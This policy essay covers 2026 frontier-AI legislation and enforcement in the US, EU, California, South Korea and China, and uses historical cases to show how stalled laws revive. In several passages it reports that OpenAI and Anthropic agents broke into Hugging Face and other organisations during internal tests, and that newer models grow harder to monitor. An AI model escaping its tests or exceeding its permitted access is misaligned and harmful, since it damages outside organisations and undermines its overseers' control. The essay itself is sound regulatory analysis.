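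Even so, the bill could create the kind of gap it was meant to prevent. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. A federal law normally takes effect as soon as the president signs it, and the sponsors' summary gives no later start date for the ban on state rules. If the ban began immediately, California would be unable to enforce its own framework requirement for up to a year before the federal one began.

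The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the bar on state laws protects "artificial intelligence developers" in general. For a model below the threshold, federal law would not require a catastrophic-risk audit, and a state could not require one either. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. That exposes the bill to the drift that Hacker describes, and states could not compensate for it.

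Trahan proposed a different approach to state laws on 19 November. Her new outline would keep stronger state protections and displace those weaker than the federal bill's "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not published the bill's new text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised bill would also cover AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

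Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law protects people more. A state might require companies to report incidents faster than Congress does, but cover fewer kinds of incident. Unless the bill compares the laws duty by duty, or names an official to decide, companies and states will have to settle such questions in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists this among the unresolved questions about Trahan's outline.

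### Three bills for three departments

Two other bipartisan bills would regulate frontier models through different departments. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the other in September 2025.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) |
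|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations |
| Department | Commerce | Homeland Security | Energy |
| Main power | Suspend or restrict a model, including during development | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Test models, and keep those of developers who refuse off the market |
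| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day |
| Committee | House Energy and Commerce | House Homeland Security | Senate Commerce |

Lieu's bill has the highest penalty and perhaps the weakest coverage. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A new model could also escape the rules in its first months on sale, because it would have no earnings from the previous year.

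Hawley and Blumenthal's bill focuses on testing before release. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". CAISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. The bill would make testing a legal requirement, though under another department.

The sponsors could combine these ideas, since a testing programme, an audit duty and a shutdown power do not conflict. But the department they choose also helps to decide which committee gets the bill. In 2026, proposals for frontier regulation were before three committees, whose chairs had no obligation to coordinate.

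### How a bill dies without a vote

A bill in Congress normally goes first to the committee responsible for its subject. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a "markup", the session at which members amend and vote on the text. The majority's leaders then decide whether the whole chamber will consider it. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when a Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. For bills before Congress in 2026, the deadline is 3 January 2027.

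The June draft covered schools, research and job training as well as AI safety, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills with most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December.

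Floor time was even scarcer. The FRONTIER Act had 164 days between its introduction and the end of the Congress, and the House was in election recess for six weeks of that time. Before the recess, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley and Blumenthal asked the leaders that month for a vote on their bill. Senate majority leader John Thune preferred a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not published. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee that had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, was also working on Thune's bill.

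Some members hoped to shorten the committee stage with a single panel on AI. Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee if the party won the House. Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule one out, and after the November elections he was due to become speaker in January 2027. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democrats' leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not taken a position on the committee. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new committee in the Senate, Associated Press reported.

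The chairs have an interest in keeping their power, but they also have a reasonable case. Existing committees have staff who know the agencies and laws that an AI bill would change, while a new panel would spend its first months hiring. House select committees often have no authority to send bills to the floor, so the older committees would have to handle the legislation anyway. Obernolte and Lieu had already led a 24-member House task force on AI in the previous Congress. In April 2026 they combined more than 20 earlier proposals in one bill, which had still not received a markup seven months later. The chairs would least like to lose the power to write and report legislation, but a select committee would help most if the House gave it that power.

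### What entered the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, so members try to attach measures that might never get their own vote. The fiscal 2026 bill, passed in December 2025, included rules on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, but it did not override state AI laws.

The negotiations over the fiscal 2027 bill concerned AI chips more than AI models. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China had strengthened support for several proposals to tighten export controls, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported putting chip restrictions in the final text. Members were still circulating versions on 1 December. The reported proposals would have limited who could buy advanced chips but would not have required American developers to test or audit their models. Lieu said his shutdown bill could pass in the "lame duck" session, the weeks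 between an election and the new Congress, but it was still in committee in late November.

Johnson and Jeffries agreed on chips, which is evidence that Congress could still act on an AI issue late in the year. But there was no frontier safety text that both supported, and members were still divided over pre-emption on 4 December.

### Fifty regimes or none

The case for pre-emption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. It can change a hiring notice for customers in Colorado, but it cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rule on training becomes the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. xAI made a similar legal argument in its suit, complaining that Colorado's law applied to systems built and used elsewhere if they affected a single Colorado resident.

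Differences between state laws can burden companies more than the duties the laws impose. If all fifty states required incident reports with their own definitions and deadlines, a company's lawyers would have to work out fifty sets of obligations while its engineers were still trying to contain the incident. Fifty audits of the same model would use up scarce auditors and might find little that one good audit missed. At least 38 states had some kind of AI law by January 2026. When Trump signed his order, he said companies could "forget it" if they needed approval from fifty states, because one hostile official would be enough to stop them.

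This is a strong argument for replacing state laws with a federal one, but a much weaker argument for removing the state laws first. Most of the 38 states had rules on matters such as bias and transparency. Only three had passed frontier safety laws, and those laws are similar and apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply. In 2026, the cost of fifty conflicting sets of frontier rules was still a forecast.

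States also supplied much of what Congress now proposes. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks and incident reports closely resemble California's, and Illinois required annual audits before the federal bill did. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state laws were putting pressure on Congress to act. Companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws have a reason to support a federal law to replace it, but they would have less reason if Congress blocked the state laws first.

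A federal floor preserves that pressure but does not give companies the uniformity they want. The Clean Air Act's rules for cars suggest a possible compromise. The Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards, but California can get a federal waiver for stricter ones, which other states may then copy, so manufacturers face at most two standards. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, or adopt a ceiling that takes effect only when the federal duties begin and an office has the staff to enforce them. Even some opponents of the present bar accept pre-emption in principle. Lieu, for example, has said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard".

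### Slowness and obstruction in 2026

Congress is slow with many bills that nobody is trying to kill. Obernolte's narrow bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies has Lieu's support, but it went to a House committee in May 2025 and still had no markup 18 months later. The FRONTIER Act was only five weeks old at the start of September, and its sponsors were still changing a central clause in November. The dispute over a select committee is also ordinary for Congress, since the chairs who resisted it were Democrats, whose party wanted to regulate AI.

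Johnson deliberately refused to schedule a vote. He said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. No leading bill was only a moratorium, so this was a poor answer to proposals for audits or incident reports. But he stated his position openly, and an election-year recess is normal. Refusing to schedule a vote had much the same effect as rejecting the bills, and it spared House members a recorded vote on a subject that worried their constituents.

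Johnson's refusal to allow a vote may not have changed the outcome. A majority of the House, 218 members when every seat is filled, can force a vote over the speaker's objections by signing a discharge petition. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many Democrats and safety groups disliked its bar on state laws, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed pre-emption by a weak federal standard. Even if Johnson had allowed a vote, the bill might well have failed in the Senate.

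The administration's campaign against state laws is better evidence of strategy than Congress's inaction. Before any federal frontier rule existed, Trump signed an order against state laws, the attorney general created a task force solely to oppose them, and the Commerce Department tied federal money to states' compliance. Slowness in Congress does not explain those decisions, though the administration may have sincerely wanted a national standard.

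Johnson's control of the House agenda ends in January 2027. If a bill setting minimum federal standards that states can exceed still gets no hearing under Democratic chairs, disputes over jurisdiction or wording will be the more likely cause. If it passes and Trump vetoes it, he will have formally rejected federal regulation, and the state laws will remain in force unless a court has struck them down.

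## What has been enforced so far

A few frontier AI rules were already binding elsewhere while Congress argued over which should apply. By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. The European Commission had gone furthest, having questioned dozens of companies and reportedly begun preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

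| Law | Binding from | Enforceable from | Enforcing body | Formal actions publicly known | Penalties publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Information requests from 24 August 2026, more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November | None |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | None | None |
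| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Fines from January 2027 at the earliest | Ministry of Science and ICT | None | None, under an announced grace period |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Compulsory registration before public launch | Warnings and suspensions for small unregistered services |

New York's RAISE Act has no record yet because it starts in January 2027.

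### A year of duties without powers

For twelve months, a developer that ignored the EU's rules on general-purpose models was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it or order it to produce documents. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the AI Office spent the year helping companies prepare, receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

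In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This included the summary of training data that the Act requires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the voluntary code of practice, though Christoph names Meta as the main holdout.

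The gap therefore shows roughly how companies behave when they face no penalty for ignoring a legal duty. Many signed a code that largely describes their existing safety practices. They were slower to publish summaries of their training data, which could help copyright owners sue them. The comparison is rough because some companies may have doubted that the rules applied to them, and older models did not yet have to comply.

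If a company had still not published its summary by 2 August 2026, the breach was continuing and the Commission could act on it from that day.

### The powers, step by step

The AI Office's powers over model developers form a ladder, which Christoph sets out article by article:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand technical documents, training summaries and other evidence of compliance.
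- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent experts issues a formal alert about a large-scale risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
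- Article 101 provides for fines.

If a developer offers commitments that would deal with a large-scale risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the case without a fine.

Lawyers disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to answer. Christoph puts it at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million, the same as for any other breach. Mondaq's figure matches the wording of Article 101. A company that expected a 3% fine for unsafe conduct but only 1% for refusing to answer would have a reason to refuse.

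The first letter puts less pressure on a company than either figure suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that ignores the first request receives a second, and only then risks a fine for not responding.

### From the first letters to a possible case

The office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety: how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored a model after release.

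Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already talking closely with them. The lack of a letter is therefore poor evidence that the office had ignored a company.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents after their agents broke into other organisations that summer. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of recalling models. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since the only power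 the Commission was known to have used was its weakest, the formal request.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on what developers told it. According to the European Commission, the expert panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how far people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

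The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

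Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she suggested this was partly because the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine for late reporting would be hard to justify if a developer learned of an attack from its victim, though not knowing might be evidence of poor monitoring.

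The companies replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the small French technology site KultureGeek and the only source for that date. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

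### Whether the Act covers a test that went wrong

The case may depend on Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's tests.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those that stem from a model's "development". That word would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that reading, the Commission would penalise the company for poor preparation, whether or not the exemption covered the test itself.

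A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, so an unreleased model creates no duty. This defence would be weaker if the tested model was already on sale. Accepting it would also let a company avoid the rules on loss of control by keeping its most dangerous model in the laboratory.

If the Commission decides that it has no case, the Act will have failed to cover the incident because of a limit that legislators wrote into it in 2024, not because anyone hollowed it out later.

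### California's law after eleven months

Developers published some of the documents SB 53 requires almost immediately. Anthropic, for example, published its compliance framework in December 2025. Most large developers already had safety frameworks, so publication is evidence that they followed the law but little evidence of how much difference the law made.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, that the framework's wording on this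 was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied.

The dispute tests the state's power to penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, which is SB 53's main advantage over a voluntary promise. It also exposes a weakness in the law, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

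No lawsuit under SB 53 was publicly known by early December. Virkkunen told the Portuguese reporters that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but she did not name the states or the laws they were using. SB 53 defines loss of control narrowly, so it would be an awkward basis for a case about the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders cannot yet count the incident reports either. Developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. After a year like 2026, an empty summary would suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are not reporting.

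### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised to impose no fines for at least a year. During that time the science ministry also planned to limit investigations to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. Its reason was that companies needed time to prepare. A survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, had found that 98% of Korean AI start-ups were not ready.

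That is a good reason to spare a start-up that forgot to label its chatbot, but it hardly applies to the world's largest developers, who were already working to similar rules in California and Europe.

The Act's safety duties cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's. The government's decree also requires that the model use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the criteria. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations, so either the ministry disputed such estimates or the extra conditions excluded Grok 4. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so a model could have crossed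 the threshold during 2026 without any announcement.

Penalties will be small even after the grace period. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The ministry said in advance that it would impose no fines in 2026, so their absence that year is not evidence of how willing it is to enforce the law. If the ministry extends the grace period in January 2027, it should be able to name what companies still need to finish.

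### China's different method

China's main check comes before launch. A company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard that developers use to prepare for the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought not to answer.

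The Chinese system may be the strictest of the four, but counting penalties would make it look inactive, because a regulator that can withhold permission has much less need of fines. However, the assessment deals mostly with political content, discrimination and personal data, and much less with escaped agents or help with weapons. The measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, a gap similar to the one that troubles the Commission.

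### How long a first large fine takes

Europe's earlier digital laws give some idea of how long an active regulator takes to issue a large fine after gaining a new power. The last column shows the date that falls the same interval after 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers began.

| Law and case | Rules applied from | Fine | Days | Equivalent date for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR), France against Google | 25 May 2018 | €50 million, 21 January 2019 | 241 | 31 March 2027 |
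| Digital Markets Act, Commission against Apple and Meta | 7 March 2024 | €700 million in total, 23 April 2025 | 412 | 18 September 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Commission against X | 25 August 2023 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 833 | 12 November 2028 |
| Data protection (GDPR), Ireland against WhatsApp | 25 May 2018 | €225 million, 2 September 2021 | 1,196 | 10 November 2029 |

By 4 December 2026 the AI Office had held its powers for 124 days, about half as long as the fastest case in the table took. The two GDPR cases also show how much the pace depends on the enforcer. French officials acted on complaints that campaigners had filed in the law's first days, while the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, took more than three years to issue its first fine of that size. Marcelin notes that national authorities have to cooperate in cross-border data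 cases. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so its record under the Digital Services Act is a better guide to its pace.

A rough calculation shows how little anyone can learn from the silence so far. Suppose that half of all active regulators would impose a first large fine within 833 days, the time the Commission took with X, and that the chance of a fine is the same every day. The probability that an active regulator has imposed none after *t* days is then

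0.5^(*t*/833)

A regulator that intends to act has a 90% chance of imposing no fines in the first 124 days, compared with 100% for one that never intends to act. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the law was hollow should therefore raise that to about 53% after 124 days without a fine. The probability rises to 67% after 833 days without one, and to 80% after 1,666 days. These numbers still overstate the evidence from an early absence of fines, because no regulator can investigate a case, hear the company's defence and fine it in the first few weeks.

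We can learn more, and sooner, from the earlier steps in enforcement. The Commission sent X an information request 48 days after the platform rules began to apply and opened formal proceedings after 115 days. Under the AI Act, it sent its first requests faster but had not opened a case by day 115, which fell on 25 November 2026. If it opens one in January, it will have taken a month or two longer than it did with X, which is not a long delay for an office with about 40 people working on the most advanced models.

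A full year without proceedings would be harder to excuse, because by August 2027 the Commission will have had the companies' admissions, two rounds of answers and time to resolve the argument about testing. If it has not opened a case, evaluated a model or explained why the Act does not apply, it will start to look as if the Commission is not using its powers. A lack of fines will become informative only from about the end of 2028. Inaction could still be due to a lack of capacity or to pressure from Washington, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

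The subject of the first AI fine will matter as well as its date. The Commission fined X for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and restricted access for researchers, all of which outsiders could see. It took longer to examine whether X did enough about illegal content. By analogy, the first AI fine may well be for a missing training summary, which would show little about whether the AI Office can judge a developer's tests for biological weapons.

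### Compliance without fines

A law can also change what companies do before anyone pays a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that paid users for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards in Europe and promised not to bring them back. The Commission made that promise binding and closed the case 105 days after opening it. Because the case ended without a fine, a count of fines would leave it out. The AI Act allows the same kind of settlement, so the Commission could end the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with enforceable rules on how the companies isolate their tests.

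The companies' incident reports are a more modest example. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about attacks that embarrassed them, presumably in part because the law required it. But they had also disclosed the attacks publicly, so the reports do not show that the companies would reveal an incident nobody else knew about.

A company can have good paperwork and poor safety. In an open letter, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Without that ability, the Commission could not tell whether a company obeys the rules or only claims to.

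Training summaries offer an easier test because anyone can read them. Each company that received a copyright request in August had either failed to publish a summary or ignored the office's informal questions. If most of them have published a usable summary by the summer of 2027, the requests will have worked without a fine. If most have not, and the office still hasn't penalised anyone, developers will have good reason to ignore future requests.

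## When campaigning revives a stalled law

Most decisions that delay or weaken AI rules are ones few voters follow, such as a missed deadline for a technical standard or a line in an agency's budget. A minister loses little by disappointing campaigners on them. Occasionally a disaster or a persistent campaign makes a neglected bill urgent, and legislators who had ignored it for years pass it within months. Political scientists have studied how this happens, mostly in fields with a much longer record than AI.

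### Why delay is cheap when few people watch

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for the making of rules on subjects that the public ignores. He studied company takeover law in Europe and Japan, and his main finding was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper, 2010, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). Salience is how much voters and the press attend to an issue compared with others.

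Culpepper attributes the companies' advantage in quiet politics mainly to their greater capacity for lobbying and to legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations. Takeover law is technical and mastering it wins no votes, so legislators rely on people who already understand it, many of whom work for the companies. A government may also refer the question to an expert committee on which those companies are well represented. Delay is then the easy choice for a minister, because acting would start a quarrel with organised companies that follow every draft, while waiting annoys only a few specialists.

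When public attention to a stalled law rises, the minister needs a reason for waiting that voters will accept. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, and that groups with little money attract that attention through press coverage. Rising public attention can also divide an industry. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on the large banks, they stopped defending their common position and each fought over its own problems.

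But companies can also win public campaigns. Swiss business associations united against a proposed inheritance tax, presented it as a threat to small firms and helped turn voters against it. They were just as united against limits on executive pay, but they lost that campaign.

### How attention arrives and fades

John Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains why a bill may wait for years and then move quickly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, worked-out proposals, and politics, including who holds power and what politicians believe the public wants. A window opens when somebody can join the three. Neither a proposal nor a visible problem leads to a law without the other.

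A disaster can give campaigners a chance to revive a stalled law. Thomas Birkland calls a disaster a potential "focusing event" if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of worse harm to come), if the harm falls on a definable place or group, and if the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. It is only "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. DeLeo and colleagues credit the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska with ending a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

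However, groups on each side of a dispute compete to define an event. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did no visible damage outside the plant, the nuclear industry argued that the accident was a success because the backup systems had worked (Birkland, 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that some groups try to widen the issue after an event and others try to contain it.

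Time helps those who want no change, because public interest in a problem tends to fade. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public suddenly discovers a problem, expects a quick solution, learns what the solution would cost and gradually loses interest, usually after another issue has arrived. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of the article, adds that Gallup's surveys on the country's most important problem show a similar pattern, with only the economy a constant concern. Downs thought the cycle most likely when a problem directly hurts a minority, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting to watch.

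Opponents can still weaken a law after it passes. Eric Patashnik studied "general-interest" reforms, which benefit the public at large but have no powerful group behind them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports that most of the reforms in Patashnik's book were weakened after enactment. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik explained that the majority behind a law eventually loses power, while its opponents regroup and return. He cited research that gives a new federal programme a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would be altered or ended within ten years.

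According to Patashnik, polls taken when a law passes are poor predictors of whether it will last. Laws survive if they create groups with a stake in them, or if companies make investments that would be expensive to reverse. He expects laws to struggle if they spread their benefits thinly and impose large costs on a few organised groups, which describes most safety regulation fairly well.

### Six conditions for revival

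These theories suggest six conditions under which public pressure should turn a stalled bill into a working law.

| Condition | Why it should matter | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| An event that people can trace to the risk | It makes the problem visible and limits rival explanations | An official inquiry or the press names the missing safeguard |
| A ready text and a sponsor | The window may close before anyone can draft a bill | A published bill with a named legislator behind it |
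| A coalition wider than specialists | It persuades politicians that ordinary voters are watching | Victims' families, unions, churches or police associations campaign for the bill |
| An electoral cost to inaction | It makes delay expensive for the people who control the timetable | Candidates promise the law, or opponents lose support over it |
| A split within the industry | It removes the claim that the rule is unworkable | Some affected companies endorse the bill or comply early |
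| Continued pressure through budgeting and commencement | Opponents return when attention has faded | Campaigners give evidence on the budget, the detailed rules and the start date |

Three cases from outside AI are a first test of these conditions. The bill became law in two cases and failed in the third despite overwhelming support in polls.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating the American drug industry in 1959. His bill would have tightened control of medicines and lowered their prices, but it lacked enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*. In June 1962 other senators and administration officials agreed on a much weaker version without him.

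Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors also gave pregnant women for morning sickness, had by then caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed clinical trials. About 20,000 patients had taken them, including at least 207 pregnant women.

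On 21 August the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had weakened the bill, issued a second report, *Drug Industry Act of 1962* (1962), with additional amendments. The Senate passed the bill two days later by 78 votes to 0. The House approved the final text by 347 to 0 on 4 October, as Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the Washington Post put Kelsey's story on its front page. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the national shock over thalidomide, rather than Kefauver's three years of hearings, with getting the law passed.

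The hearings still mattered, because they had produced the bill that Congress amended. Britain, where thalidomide had been on general sale, had no comparable bill ready. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* dates Britain's Medicines Act to 1968 and its implementation to 1971. In the meantime, British companies submitted new drugs to an expert committee by voluntary agreement. Britain had suffered more from thalidomide than the United States, yet took about nine years longer to bring a law into force. This is good evidence that having a bill already drafted helps, although the two legislatures also differed in other ways.

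The remedy only loosely matched the disaster. The new law regulated clinical trials, which did address what had gone wrong in America. But its most famous clause required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective, and nobody doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver had already wanted that clause for other reasons. He still lost most of his provisions on prices, which were unrelated to birth defects and strongly opposed by the industry.

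The rules took effect in February 1963, only four months after the signature. But the FDA also had to review thousands of older drugs that it had approved before 1962 without proof that they worked, and it went so slowly that the American Public Health Association sued. In 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to keep to a timetable. By then the public had long since stopped thinking about thalidomide, so the pressure had to come from a professional association.

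The law also had drawbacks. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the new requirements for this fall and for higher prices. Some of the drugs that went unapproved were presumably useless, but Congress voted unanimously in the middle of a scandal and is unlikely to have weighed these effects carefully.

### Martyn's Law

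On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena. One of them was Martyn Hett, who was 29. His mother, Figen Murray, later noticed that other venues still had little or no security, and in 2019 she began to campaign for a law requiring them to prepare for an attack.

Ministers said in January 2020 that they supported her. Their next steps would look familiar to anyone who has followed Britain's AI bill:

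- A public consultation ran from February to July 2021.
- The government published a draft bill in May 2023. That July the Commons Home Affairs Committee warned that it would burden small venues disproportionately.
- Ministers consulted again in early 2024 on the duties of smaller venues.
- On 22 May 2024, the seventh anniversary of the bombing, Murray finished a walk from Manchester to Downing Street. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised her that he would introduce the bill before the summer, and a few hours later he called a general election, which ended the session.

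Labour had promised the law in its manifesto and introduced the bill in September 2024. The Commons gave it second and third readings without a recorded vote, and it became the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act on 3 April 2025, nearly eight years after the attack.

Murray and her allies did much to keep the issue alive for that long, with no second disaster of the same kind to help them. The group, which included a former senior counter-terrorism officer and other survivors of attacks, gave journalists a reason to return to the subject at each anniversary. The public inquiry into the bombing also helped when its June 2021 report found serious failures in the arena's security and recommended a legal duty of this kind. The campaign shows that a small group can renew public attention that would otherwise fade as Downs's cycle describes.

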